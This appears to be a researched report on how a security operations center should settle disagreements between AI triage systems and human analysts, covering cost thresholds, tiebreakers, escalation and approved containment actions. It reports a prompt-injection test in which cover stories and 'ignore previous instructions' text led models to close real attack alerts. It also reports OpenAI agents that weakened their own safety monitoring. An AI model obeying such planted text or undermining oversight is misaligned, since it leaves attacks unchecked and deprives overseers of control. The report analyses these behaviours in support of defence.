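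Bono's control group gives a rough idea of what independent judgment can add. Analysts who never saw the AI's verdict caught 83% of the attacks it had falsely labeled benign, while those who saw it caught 54%. The control group also raised false alarms on 35% of the harmless emails, compared with 14% for analysts who saw the verdict. Ideally, a SOC would use the analyst's first verdict to catch the AI's misses and the AI's verdict to reduce the analyst's false alarms. None of the experiments described here tested that arrangement with SOC analysts.

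If analysts investigate every alert before they see the AI's report, the SOC loses most of the time the AI was supposed to save. It makes more sense to do this for a random sample of alerts and for those where a missed attack would do the most harm.

Recording an analyst's first view also helps the SOC interpret its statistics on how often analysts and the AI agree. If an analyst independently judges an alert benign and the AI agrees, that is some evidence that both are right. The agreement is much weaker evidence if the analyst first thought the alert was malicious and changed to benign after reading the AI's explanation.

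The SOC could also ask analysts for a short reason, but it shouldn't treat an analyst's confidence as proof that the reason is right. Moosmann and colleagues found that analysts' expertise and self-confidence did not reflect how accurate their explanations were.

### Loss of skill

To catch the AI's mistakes, an analyst must be able to judge alerts without it, and that ability might fade with less practice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the best-known warning of this, a study of doctors who began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% before the AI's introduction to 22.4% afterwards.

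A drop of that size would matter, but this was a before-and-after comparison, so differences in patients or working conditions could have caused some of it. The result is little more than a reason to watch for the same problem in a SOC. None of the SOC studies described so far tested analysts' unaided skill before and after they started using an AI.

The effect could go either way in a SOC. In Tariq and colleagues' email task, people who started with the AI and then worked alone kept improving, though each judged only six emails in total. Automatic closure might even help analysts recognize attacks, because attacks would make up a larger share of the alerts they see. Training on a higher share of threats similarly helped people in Dutt and colleagues' experiment.

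But those analysts would also see much less harmless activity, and they need to know what is normal on their network to recognize what isn't. Junior analysts could be affected most, because they traditionally learn the job by triaging the routine alerts that an AI would close. A SOC could check for this by occasionally giving analysts alerts with known answers and no AI, starting before it introduces the AI to establish a baseline.

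## Whose verdict should stand

When an AI and an analyst disagree about an alert, following whichever is right more often can be a mistake, because a missed attack usually does far more harm than an unnecessary review. The SOC needs to know how likely an attack is given both verdicts, and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When an alert is safe enough to close

Suppose an alert has probability *p* of being an attack, a missed attack causes an average loss of *L*, and a review costs *c*. Closing the alert without a review has an expected cost of *pL*. If a review would always catch the attack, the SOC should close the alert only when:

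*pL* < *c*, or equivalently *p* < *c*/*L*

Real reviewers miss some attacks. If they catch a share *d* of attacks, the threshold rises to *c*/(*dL*), because a review that can miss the attack is worth less.

Prophet Security's respondents reported that an investigation takes 75 minutes on average, so a review costs $100 if an analyst's time costs $80 an hour. Ndichu and colleagues cite IBM's figure of $4.88 million for the average data breach in 2024. Most missed attacks do much less damage, so suppose that one in 100 leads to an average breach and the rest cost nothing. Then *L* is $48,800 and the threshold is about 0.2%, or one alert in 488.

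In the earlier example of 10,000 alerts with 10 attacks, a randomly chosen alert has an expected loss of about $49, so reviewing all of them would cost more than it saves. But an alert the AI marks malicious has an 8% chance of being an attack and an expected loss of about $4,000, so it is worth reviewing. An alert the AI marks benign has an expected loss of about $5, so the SOC should close it.

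The least certain number is *L*. If one missed attack in ten led to an average breach, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, and even a randomly chosen alert would be worth reviewing.

Chowdhury and Tanvir use a slightly different formula, in which the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. It includes the cost of a review only when the alert turns out to be harmless. When a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, their formula gives 9% and the other gives 10%. The two are nearly identical when a miss costs hundreds of times as much.

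Both formulas need a real probability, which an AI's stated confidence may not be. In Canale's experiments, every small model fine-tuned for triage output a confidence of 0.9 with every answer. A SOC would do better to estimate *p* from the outcomes of similar past alerts that received the same verdict.

### Four rules on the same 1,000 emails

Microsoft's phishing trial, which included deliberately wrong AI verdicts, can be used to compare rules for settling disagreements. If 120 of 1,000 reported emails were phishing, an AI with 80% precision and recall would mark 120 emails malicious. Of those, 96 would be phishing, and the AI would miss the other 24 phishing emails.

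At the error rates of the analysts who saw the AI's verdicts in Bono's trial, four possible rules give these approximate results:

| Rule | Phishing caught (of 120) | False alarms | Emails reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst decides every email | 97 | 133 | 1,000 |
| AI closes benign emails, analyst decides the rest | 84 | 13 | 120 |
| AI decides every email | 96 | 24 | 0 |
| More suspicious verdict wins | 109 | 144 | 880 |

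Under the last rule, analysts review only the emails that the AI called benign, since its verdicts of "malicious" stand anyway. The first row applies to analysts who see the AI's verdicts. At the control group's rates, analysts working without AI would catch about 99 phishing emails and raise 311 false alarms.

The four rules differ in whether analysts may overrule the AI's malicious verdicts and whether they check its benign ones. Allowing overrules prevents about 11 false alarms but causes analysts to miss about 12 attacks. Checking benign verdicts catches 13 more attacks but adds 120 false alarms and 880 reviews.

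The first trade looks bad unless a false alarm does about as much harm as a missed attack. That is unlikely for a reported email, where a false alarm might mean deleting a legitimate message, but it could be true if a malicious verdict leads to shutting down a hospital's server.

Whether the second trade is worth making depends on prices. Suppose a review costs $3, which pays for just over two minutes of an analyst's time, and a false alarm costs another $50 in follow-up work and disruption. The cheapest rule is then to let the more suspicious verdict win if a missed phishing email costs more than about $670 on average. Between $17 and $670, the AI should decide alone. Below $17, the AI should close the emails it judges benign and the analyst should decide the rest. Having the analyst decide every email is never the cheapest rule at these prices.

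The trial scored a miss as four times as costly as a false alarm. That ratio would put a miss at $200 and favor letting the AI decide.

### What a disagreement reveals

The same calculation gives the share of phishing in each combination of verdicts:

| AI's verdict | Analyst's verdict | Emails | Share that are phishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 97 | 87% |
| Malicious | Benign | 23 | 51% |
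| Benign | Malicious | 133 | 10% |
| Benign | Benign | 747 | 1.5% |

When the AI flags an email as malicious and the analyst judges it benign, the chance that it is phishing is 51%, down from 80% based on the AI's flag alone. The trial is small, so the true figure could easily be 40% or 60% instead of 51%.

In the reverse case, when the AI's verdict is benign but the analyst suspects phishing, the chance of phishing is about 10%, up from 2.7% based on the AI's verdict alone. The analyst is usually wrong in these disagreements, but a 10% chance of an attack can still be far too high to ignore.

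Suppose a senior analyst could settle a disagreement with a thorough review costing $100. The review would pay for itself if a missed phishing email costs more than about $200 when only the AI suspects the email, or about $1,000 when only the original analyst does. Unless a miss costs less than these amounts, neither one's benign verdict should close an email that the other suspects.

Reviewing disagreements won't catch every phishing email. About 11 of the 747 emails that both the AI and the analyst called benign are phishing, nearly as many as among the 23 that the AI flagged and the analyst dismissed.

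### Why the two verdicts are not independent evidence

It's tempting to treat the AI and the analyst as two separate witnesses. If they were, the SOC could multiply the strength of their evidence:

odds of an attack after both verdicts = odds before × strength of the AI's verdict × strength of the analyst's verdict

A verdict's strength is how often attacks receive it divided by how often harmless emails do. Among emails the AI labeled benign, the control group called 17% of the phishing emails and 65% of the harmless ones benign, so their benign verdict has a strength of about 0.26. It lowers the chance of an attack from the 2.7% that remains after the AI's benign verdict to about 0.7%. For analysts who saw the AI's verdict, the chance is 1.5%, about twice as high, because they were more inclined to agree with the AI and their agreement was therefore weaker evidence.

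*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes independence as an idealized case in which neither side can see the other's output. Hiding the verdicts wouldn't make the AI and the analyst fully independent, because they often read the same incomplete logs and can find the same attacks hard to recognize. Bono's trial can't measure this overlap because its AI misses were planted.

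In *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how much the mistakes of two machine learning models overlap. They used different methods to train the models to rate the severity of network activity, then tested both on 82,332 records. Each model was wrong on 19–20% of the records, and both were wrong on the same 13.4%. If their mistakes had been independent, that overlap would have been 3.8%.

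They also tested a rule that follows the more severe rating whenever the models disagree. Averaging the models' predictions rated 4.8% of records too low, and the rule reduced this to 2.2%. Of the ratings that were still too low, 91% were on records where the models agreed, which the rule can't correct. When the researchers used a stronger version of one model, the two disagreed less often and slightly more records were rated too low. A SOC that reviews only disagreements could run into the same problem as its AI improves.

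A person and an AI should share fewer errors than two AI models trained on the same data. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared panels of three people with AI models on questions about AI safety. The correlation between errors was 0.41 for a panel and a model, and 0.60 for two models, where 0 means no relationship. A panel and a model both got the same question wrong 21–22% of the time, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. So an analyst's second opinion is probably more useful than another AI's, but less useful than it would be if the analyst's errors were independent of the AI's.

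*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls people's failure to account for this overlap "correlation neglect." The safest fix is to skip the multiplication and count how often past disagreements of each kind turned out to be attacks.

### When a different rule becomes best

The results for 1,000 emails depend on phishing being fairly common and the AI being fairly accurate. The next table changes those two conditions but keeps the same prices and analyst error rates. When only the share of phishing drops, the AI's recall and false positive rate stay the same, so its precision falls.

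| Phishing share | AI's recall | AI's precision | Let analysts overrule malicious verdicts if a miss costs less than | Have analysts check benign verdicts if a miss costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 80% | 80% | $17 | $670 |
| 1% | 80% | 23% | $540 | $8,900 |
| 0.1% | 80% | 3% | $5,700 | $90,000 |
| 12% | 95% | 95% | Never worthwhile | $2,700 |
| 12% | 50% | 20% | $640 | $200 |

If a missed attack costs $5,000, whose verdict should stand depends on what share of emails is phishing. At 12%, the more suspicious verdict should stand. At 1%, the AI should decide alone. At 0.1%, the AI should close the emails it judges benign and analysts should decide the rest, because nearly all the AI's alarms are false at that rate and analysts are useful for dismissing them.

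Having the analyst decide everything is the cheapest rule only in the last row, and only if a miss costs between about $200 and $640. In that row, the AI is so inaccurate that analysts need to correct both its misses and its false alarms.

A 0.1% base rate also changes how likely a disputed alert is to be an attack. At that rate, an alert that the AI calls malicious and the analyst calls benign has about a 0.8% chance of being an attack, while the reverse case has a 0.08% chance. With the 0.2% threshold from the first example, the SOC should take a second look when only the AI calls an alert malicious, but not when only the analyst does.

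These figures are a better guide to direction than to exact values. Analysts who know that an AI's alarms are usually wrong would probably dismiss more of them, and people get worse at spotting attacks as attacks become rarer. Alerts that take over an hour to investigate would also have very different break-even points from emails.

### The case for the analyst

Ndichu and colleagues surveyed 119 publications and concluded that the evidence doesn't yet support fully autonomous decisions. They see accountability as one of analysts' contributions. If a SOC misses an attack, someone has to explain the decision and answer for it, and an AI can't do that in the way an employee can. Analysts can also learn things that aren't in any log, for example by phoning the person whose account set off the alert.

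Giving the AI the last word also carries a practical risk, because an AI can repeat a bad habit across the whole queue, while an analyst with the same habit affects only the alerts they handle.

But someone can be accountable without making every decision. A SOC manager can take responsibility for the rule that lets an AI close certain alerts, much as managers already do for detection rules. Fear of blame can also distort an analyst's verdict, as it did for the analysts who reported too much to their customers.

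A simulation from September 2026 gives a more surprising objection. Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, modeled three AI-assisted detectors followed by an analyst who correctly confirms 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms. They varied how many of the detectors' alerts the analyst reviews:

| Share of alerts reviewed | Attacks detected | Harmless events that lead to a false alarm |
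|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Full review lowered detection from 0.971 to 0.885. This follows almost directly from the model's assumptions. The system acts automatically on every alert that the analyst doesn't review, so a review can only cancel a response, and an analyst who wrongly dismisses one attack in ten will cancel some correct responses.

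In many SOCs, an alert that nobody reviews stays in the queue, so more review would increase detection. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were never investigated and only 2% of organizations fully investigated every alert. Dropzone sells AI for this work, but other surveys also find large backlogs. In practice, a rule that the analyst decides everything often leaves about half the alerts without any decision.

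In Aljumaily and colleagues' model, detection and false alarms both fall in a straight line as analyst review increases. If each mistake and each review has a fixed cost, the cheapest choice is therefore either no review or full review, so the model doesn't really support their conclusion that the best amount lies somewhere in between. In the simulation, 2% of events are attacks, and going from 12% review to full review prevents about 68 false alarms for each additional attack missed. A SOC should prefer full review if those 68 false alarms would cost more than the missed attack and the extra reviewing time. A middle amount makes sense if analysts review the most doubtful alerts first, an approach the researchers leave for future work.

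The trial supports part of this model. Bono's analysts dismissed 12% of the phishing emails that the AI had correctly flagged, close to the 10% in the simulation. But they dismissed only 46% of the AI's false alarms, compared with 95% in the simulation, so analysts may remove fewer false alarms in practice than the simulated ones did.

### The case for letting the AI close alerts

Bono holds that an AI verdict of benign should be final, and the strongest argument for this is the time it saves analysts. Catching one more phishing email would take two hours of review and produce about nine false alarms. If attacks made up 1% of the queue, catching one more would take about 13 times as long.

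Bono's preferred rule still misses the most attacks of the four, at 36. Analysts cause 12 of those misses by dismissing correct alarms, so a SOC could adopt automatic closure and reduce its misses by making the AI's alarms harder to dismiss, for example by requiring a second analyst to agree.

Attackers can also try to trick an AI into closing alerts about their attacks. Canale tested an attacker that could add text to fields it legitimately controlled, see the AI's verdict and try again. Instructions such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but cover stories sometimes did. One successful attacker named a program as if the company's engineers had authorized it for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the attacker got a small Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it had previously kept open. The figure for Gemini 4 was 17% within four attempts.

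A real attacker usually wouldn't see the verdict, so these rates are probably too high for most situations. The average error rate of an AI's benign verdicts can still understate the risk from an attacker who is trying to get one. Canale's policy of sending the riskiest alerts to analysts regardless of the AI's verdict helps, because an attacker can't get those alerts closed just by fooling the AI with a cover story.

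### The case for letting the AI act alone

Curt Aubley wants AI to have more authority, both to close alerts and to stop attacks. In *Autonomous AI Defense*, Aubley (2026) argues that it's time to "take AI off the leash" because autonomous AI can detect and fix threats at machine speed. Aubley is the chief executive of Sevii, according to eSecurity Planet's *Curt Aubley*, and so may have a commercial interest in this position.

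The argument is strongest when an attack does most of its damage before an analyst could respond. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, says in *Machine Speed is a lie* (MalwareTech blog, 2026) that the defenses that stop fast attacks don't need AI. He points out that self-spreading attacks go back to the Morris worm of 1988. This weakens the claim that only AI can keep up, but an AI that responds sooner than an analyst could still reduce the damage when those defenses fail.

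Canale's simulation measured both the gain and the cost of automatic action. It included 73 attacks, some of which never raised an alert:

| Who responds | Attacks contained | Median time to contain | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews every alert | 32 | 28.7 minutes | 76 |
| AI contains or closes alerts it is confident about | 17 | 8.9 minutes | 6 |

The AI was three times as fast but contained about half as many attacks. It also took about 16 containment actions a day, two of them against harmless activity, for example by isolating an engineer who was dealing with an incident.

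In the comparison, the AI automatically contained attacks when it was confident they were malicious and closed alerts when it judged them benign. Those closures appear to explain the lost attacks. A SOC could let the AI contain attacks but not close alerts, which might keep most of the speed without those losses, though Canale didn't test that arrangement.

The cost rule for containment differs from the one for closing alerts. Let *H* be the harm that an attack would do while waiting for a review, and *D* the cost of wrongly containing something harmless for that time. The AI should act first if *pH* > (1 − *p*)*D*, which means:

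*p* > *D*/(*D* + *H*)

A single confidence threshold for all containment makes little sense, because isolating some machines costs far more than isolating others. Suppose an attack would do $5,000 of harm in half an hour. If isolating a laptop for that long costs $50 in lost work, the AI should isolate it whenever an attack is more than about 1% likely. If isolating a payment server costs $50,000, the AI should wait unless an attack is at least 91% likely.

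Waiting for more evidence can cost more than deciding immediately, even when an attack does damage slowly. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulated alarms from industrial sensors under 144 combinations of costs, review quality and attack rates. Waiting six hours had the lowest cost in 113 of them, but only because the simulation assigned no cost to waiting. Deciding immediately became better once an ongoing attack caused more than about 0.4–0.8% of the full loss per hour.

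Large potential losses can make automatic action look justified on thin evidence. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) works through the case of MGM Resorts, a casino company, starting from a 2% chance of an active breach on any given day. An alert about a suspicious password reset raises the probability to 37.9%, above the paper's 21.9% threshold for starting automated monitoring. With a potential loss of $68.42 million, the expected loss from doing nothing is about $26 million.

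That result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the chance of a breach on a given day were 0.1%, the same alert would raise it to only 2.9%, far below the threshold. More monitoring might still be sensible, since it disrupts very little, but locking many accounts would be hard to justify.

### The case for a third party

Neither side should get automatic priority, because someone else may be able to find out who is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond AI advice* that a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answer. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't.

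Berger and colleagues reconstructed this procedure from ten existing datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. In all ten datasets, it was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a tiebreaker in 22–49% of cases.

The advantage came from people's reluctance to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, that person accepted its answer only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the tiebreaker did worse, rejecting its answer 47% of the time, compared with 80% for the people who received advice. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

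None of the datasets came from a SOC, but the trial's control group gives a rough idea of how the tiebreaker procedure might work on the 1,000 emails. If two analysts' mistakes were independent, it would catch about 109 phishing emails and raise 122 false alarms. Always accepting the more suspicious verdict would also catch about 109 but raise 144 false alarms. The tiebreaker procedure would need about 470 more reviews (1,350 instead of 880) to prevent those 22 additional false alarms.

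That estimate is optimistic, because two analysts will often find the same emails confusing. If they always made the same mistakes, the results would be the same as for one analyst without AI, with 99 caught and 311 false alarms. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows mathematically that the procedure works best when people and the AI are about equally accurate and their answers don't overlap too much.

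A simple majority vote also gives a missed attack the same weight as a false alarm. A SOC using a tiebreaker could require stronger evidence to close an alert than to keep it open. Tsegai and colleagues do this with the AI judge in their system. They also instruct it to base its confidence on the evidence and not on "how persuasive the arguments were". But the judge runs on the same model as the agents it judges, so it may miss the same things they do. A person would be a more independent tiebreaker for alerts where a miss would do serious damage.

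The tiebreaker should look at the evidence before learning who gave which verdict, so that seniority or trust in the AI doesn't settle the question. A fact anyone can check should outweigh either verdict. In the university SOC's false alarm about a database attack, the analyst was right to overrule the AI because the web request was for an ordinary image. If the AI had found the image and the analyst had suspected an attack, the AI's verdict should have stood.

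Some disputes will remain after the third person has looked. The alert should then stay open if the chance of an attack is still above the SOC's threshold, even if two of the three called it benign.

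## What the AI should do when it disagrees with an analyst

A disputed alert can take a while to settle, and if the attack is real, the attacker keeps working in the meantime. The AI needs to know whom to contact, what to send, how long to wait and what it may do before a person decides. These rules would cover the main cases:

| Situation | Whom the AI tells | What it sends | How long it waits | What it may do meanwhile |
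|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI suspects an attack and the analyst closes the alert | The analyst, plus a second analyst if a missed attack would be severe | The records behind its suspicion, and what the analyst's reason leaves unexplained | Ordinary alerts close at once; severe ones stay open until the second analyst decides | Search the logs and watch for new evidence |
| The AI sees no attack and the analyst suspects one | The analyst | Records that explain the activity, and any gaps in its searches | Until a person closes the alert | Run searches for the analyst |
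| The AI wants containment and the analyst refuses | The analyst, then the incident lead if the threat is severe | The exact action, the damage it might prevent and how to undo it | Until the incident lead decides | Search and watch, but not contain |
| Nobody answers | The analyst on call, then a backup, then the manager | A short summary and a list of anything it has already done | 5 minutes before trying again, 15 before moving up | Take reversible actions that the SOC approved in advance |

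The waiting times are only starting points, since none of the studies described so far tested any. A SOC should shorten them for attacks that spread quickly.

### What AI developers want their models to do

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. A model that disagrees with the people it works for should raise concerns, ask for clarification or decline to continue, and avoid drastic action on its own. It can refuse to take part as a "conscientious objector", but if someone with the proper authority tells it to stop, it shouldn't use lies or sabotage to carry on.

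Their reasons apply well to a security operations center (SOC). A model often lacks context and can't always check what people tell it, and someone may be deceiving it to provoke a harmful intervention. It can also repeat one mistake many times. For example, an AI that doesn't know about a company's nightly backups could cut off the backup server every night.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says a model should generally follow the operator, meaning the business that deploys it, when the operator and an individual user want different things. In a SOC, the operator is whoever sets the AI's rules, and the analyst is a user. If the rules are to send certain closed alerts to a second analyst, the AI can do so without undermining the first. Without such a rule, it should tell the analyst that it disagrees and take no further action.

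OpenAI updated its equivalent document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls for models that use good judgment while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), describes a new principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop the AI. The order of authority is similar to Anthropic's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and users direct the work within those constraints.

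An older version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has more detailed rules that suit a SOC. The model may push back politely but should respect the user's final decision. It should also agree in advance on what it may do alone and when it must ask, and stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice, so these rules probably still apply in some form.

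Neither company wrote its rules for SOCs, and a model might not follow them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. A SOC should therefore also limit the AI's access so that it can't take unapproved actions.

### When the analyst closes an alert that the AI finds suspicious

The AI should state its disagreement once and attach the evidence. If the analyst wrote "nightly backup" but the data went to an address that the backups never use, the AI should send both records and point out the mismatch. If the analyst gave no reason, the AI can ask for one, since the analyst may know something that isn't in any log.

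The AI has reason to speak up when it disagrees with an analyst, because it is often right. In the calculation based on Microsoft's phishing trial, about half of the emails that the AI flagged and the analyst dismissed were phishing. But an analyst who correctly dismissed one of the others might give in to a confident objection. A specific record is safer to send than a confidence score, because the analyst can check the record.

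The AI shouldn't repeat its objection, because repeating the same evidence doesn't make an attack more likely. In the earlier queue of 10,000 alerts, at the dismissal rates from the phishing trial, analysts would close about 47 of the 109 alerts that the AI marks malicious, including one real attack. Sending two reminders after each objection would increase the number of messages from about 47 to 141 without covering any more real attacks.

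Analysts can also learn to ignore all of the AI's objections if it objects repeatedly. OpenAI warned in the 2025 version that people asked to confirm too many trivial actions could start approving everything automatically. Analysts who already suppress whole classes of alerts could easily start ignoring the AI's objections too.

The AI should also be selective about when it objects. At the university SOC, it would have sent 7 objections instead of 33 if it had objected only when its verdict was "malicious", not when it was uncertain.

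If the AI objects only once, a busy analyst may not read the objection. It makes sense for the SOC to accept that risk for minor alerts and bring in another person for severe ones. Requiring analysts to acknowledge the objection before the ticket closes would be less effective, because people soon learn to click through such prompts.

### When the AI may reopen an alert

Once a person has considered the AI's objection and closed the alert, the AI should reopen it only on new evidence. New evidence is a record that neither side had seen, or proof that the analyst's reason was false, such as the discovery that a change request the analyst cited doesn't exist. A new interpretation of the same records shouldn't count, because self-review made the AI's verdicts less accurate in the tests by Tsegai and colleagues.

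A patient attacker may leave no new evidence for weeks, and this rule would leave a bad closure in place during that time. The AI can reduce that risk by watching for specific events the attack would lead to, such as a second login from the same address. Each watch needs an end date, or the list of old suspicions will keep growing.

Closing one alert shouldn't clear everything connected to it. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга*, a Russian opinion piece, that one alert can be false while related events still need investigation. The AI should still be free to raise a separate alert if something else happens on the same account.

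### When a second analyst should look

A second look takes time, so a SOC has to decide which closed alerts deserve one. In the 10,000-alert example, about 2.3% of the alerts that the AI called malicious and the analyst dismissed would be real attacks. If a second look costs $100, it is worth the money when a missed attack would cost more than about $4,400. If analysts were good enough to dismiss 95% of false alarms, that threshold would rise to about $8,900. The threshold for "severe" can therefore be fairly low, and an alert about an account that can approve payments would easily meet it.

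Breast screening offers a precedent with measured results. In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to call the woman back. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied more than 460,000 women, over half of whom had mammograms read with AI support. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI found it highly suspicious, the software asked the radiologist to look again. This happened about 4,000 times, and radiologists accepted the suggestion in roughly a quarter of cases, which led to about 200 cancer diagnoses. The other radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Asking for a second look may also work somewhat less well in a SOC, because a radiologist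 has the evidence in the mammogram, while an analyst may have to go looking for it.

The main objection to asking a second analyst is that many SOCs don't have one available, especially at night. A second analyst who sees a colleague's verdict first may also barely look at the evidence. With more people involved, each may assume that someone else has checked it.

### Why one person should own a disputed alert

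*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents. In one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the finished one showed which goal the agents had favored.

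The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. All nine ran on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two, which were less capable.

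Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, so they found fewer harmful results. When they found one, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. The missing checks therefore likely caused the gap, though this result doesn't prove it.

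Several of the measures they tried resemble things a SOC might do:

| Measure | Effect on the sepsis task |
|---|---|
| Agents review each other's work | Didn't close the gap |
| Agents must report safety concerns to the manager | Didn't close the gap |
| The manager writes a safety document | About 15 points better than the basic team |
| One agent is in charge of safety and can change any file | About 26 points better |
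| A safety document and an agent in charge | About 32 points better |

The measure in the second row failed, possibly because an agent that never tests the whole program has no concern to report. A SOC whose only rule is to escalate concerns could fail the same way. The combination in the last row was also the most reliable measure in a second task, a news recommender, although the gaps there were smaller and diffusion of responsibility explained them less well.

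Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, without people or security alerts. Still, the finding suggests that each disputed alert should have one named owner, who examines the whole alert and not just the first analyst's reasoning. The owner also needs the power to reopen the alert and order containment. When the AI consists of several agents, the SOC should make one responsible for sending the objection.

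### When the analyst suspects an attack and the AI doesn't

When the AI thinks an alert is harmless and the analyst disagrees, the alert should stay open until a person closes it. The AI can send the analyst the records that explain the activity, and it should list what it searched and what it couldn't search. If the AI has already closed the alert and an analyst reopens it, the AI shouldn't be able to close it again.

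This rule will keep a lot of harmless alerts open. In the phishing calculation, only about 10% of the emails suspected by the analyst alone were actually phishing. But if the AI has a fact that settles the matter, such as a matching scheduled scan, it can show that to the analyst. If it has no such fact, it hasn't met the stricter standard of evidence for closing an alert.

The AI should show the analyst the records before it calls an alert benign. In Microsoft's trial, false benign verdicts led analysts to miss more attacks, so an AI that argues for its verdict could talk an analyst out of a correct suspicion.

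An analyst may want to contain something the AI considers harmless. The AI should mention any serious downside before it starts, then contain it if the analyst has the authority to order that. Askell and Carlsmith compare this to a surgeon, who should raise doubts before an operation instead of stopping partway through. A half-finished containment can be worse than none. For example, if the AI resets a password but leaves the attacker's existing sessions active, the reset may alert the attacker without locking them out.

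### When the analyst refuses containment

If an analyst refuses to isolate a machine or disable an account, the refusal should stand unless a person with more authority overturns it. The AI can make its case to the incident lead when the threat is severe. It shouldn't ask another agent to take the refused action, or look for a similar one that the analyst didn't explicitly forbid.

The AI should accept an analyst's refusal, though there is a decent case against this. Under the earlier rule, the AI should act first whenever waiting would do more harm than a mistake, and a refusal alone doesn't change how much harm either would do. But the analyst may know something that changes the AI's estimate, such as that the machine is running payroll. An AI that overrides refusals whenever its own estimate is high enough would also be hard to stop when the estimate is wrong.

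A better way to respond faster is to approve some actions before an attack. Products already work like this. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) describes an agent that automatically contains high-confidence threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption lets a SOC exempt chosen users and devices.

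Antipov would let an AI investigate freely within powers granted in advance but put tighter limits on its power to block systems and remove people's access. To set those limits, a SOC has to know what each machine does, who is responsible for it and what would stop working without it. Many companies don't have a record of this, and they should probably limit automatic containment to ordinary staff accounts and laptops until they do.

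A SOC's approvals might look like this:

| Action | How to undo it | What undoing it can't restore | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End an account's active sessions | The user signs in again | A few minutes of work | The AI, unless an analyst has refused |
| Block sign-ins to an ordinary account | An analyst unblocks it | Hours of work, if nobody is on duty | The AI, if nobody answers |
| Isolate a laptop | An analyst reconnects it | Hours of work, and any data the malware destroys in response | The AI, if nobody answers |
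| Isolate a payment server | An analyst reconnects it | Lost sales | A person |
| Delete files or wipe a machine | Often impossible | Data and evidence | A person |

Even a "reversible" action can have lasting effects. An analyst can reconnect a hospital's computer in seconds, but that won't undo a delay in treatment. The *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, published in 2012 by the US standards agency NIST, describes malware that regularly contacts another machine and destroys the data on its host when it can't get through. Isolation would then cause the damage it was meant to prevent. That risk may be acceptable for one laptop, but it is a good reason to keep important servers off the approved list.

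The approval should also expire. OpenAI required a "shutdown timer" in the 2025 version, after which the model stops acting until someone confirms a new set of limits. In a SOC, the timer should stop the AI from taking further containment actions, but those already in place should stay until a person decides to lift them, since lifting them automatically could let the attacker back in.

### When nobody answers

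An AI shouldn't treat silence as agreement to close an alert or contain something. It should keep the alert open and try someone else. NIST's 2012 guide recommends repeating the first contact attempt, waiting perhaps 15 minutes, then escalating to the team's manager and then higher management until someone responds. NIST replaced the guide in 2025, but this advice still makes sense.

Fifteen minutes can be too long. The attacker at the Illinois supercomputing center was downloading files within two minutes. Advance approval helps most in such cases, because the AI can take a reversible action that causes little disruption while it tries to reach someone.

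An attacker could exploit the rule by faking signs of a break-in on many accounts at once, so that the AI locks out half the company. The AI could also do this by repeating a mistake. A SOC can limit the damage by capping the number of accounts or machines the AI may contain in an hour without a person's approval. The cap could slow the response to a real attack that spreads quickly, so reaching it should trigger an urgent call to the manager.

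Night calls wear people out too, so the AI should phone only when the harm from waiting until morning would justify the call. It should put everything else at the top of the morning queue.

### When the analyst's account may be compromised

The rules so far assume that the person overruling the AI really is the analyst. An attacker who takes over an analyst's account could use it to close every alert about the attack.

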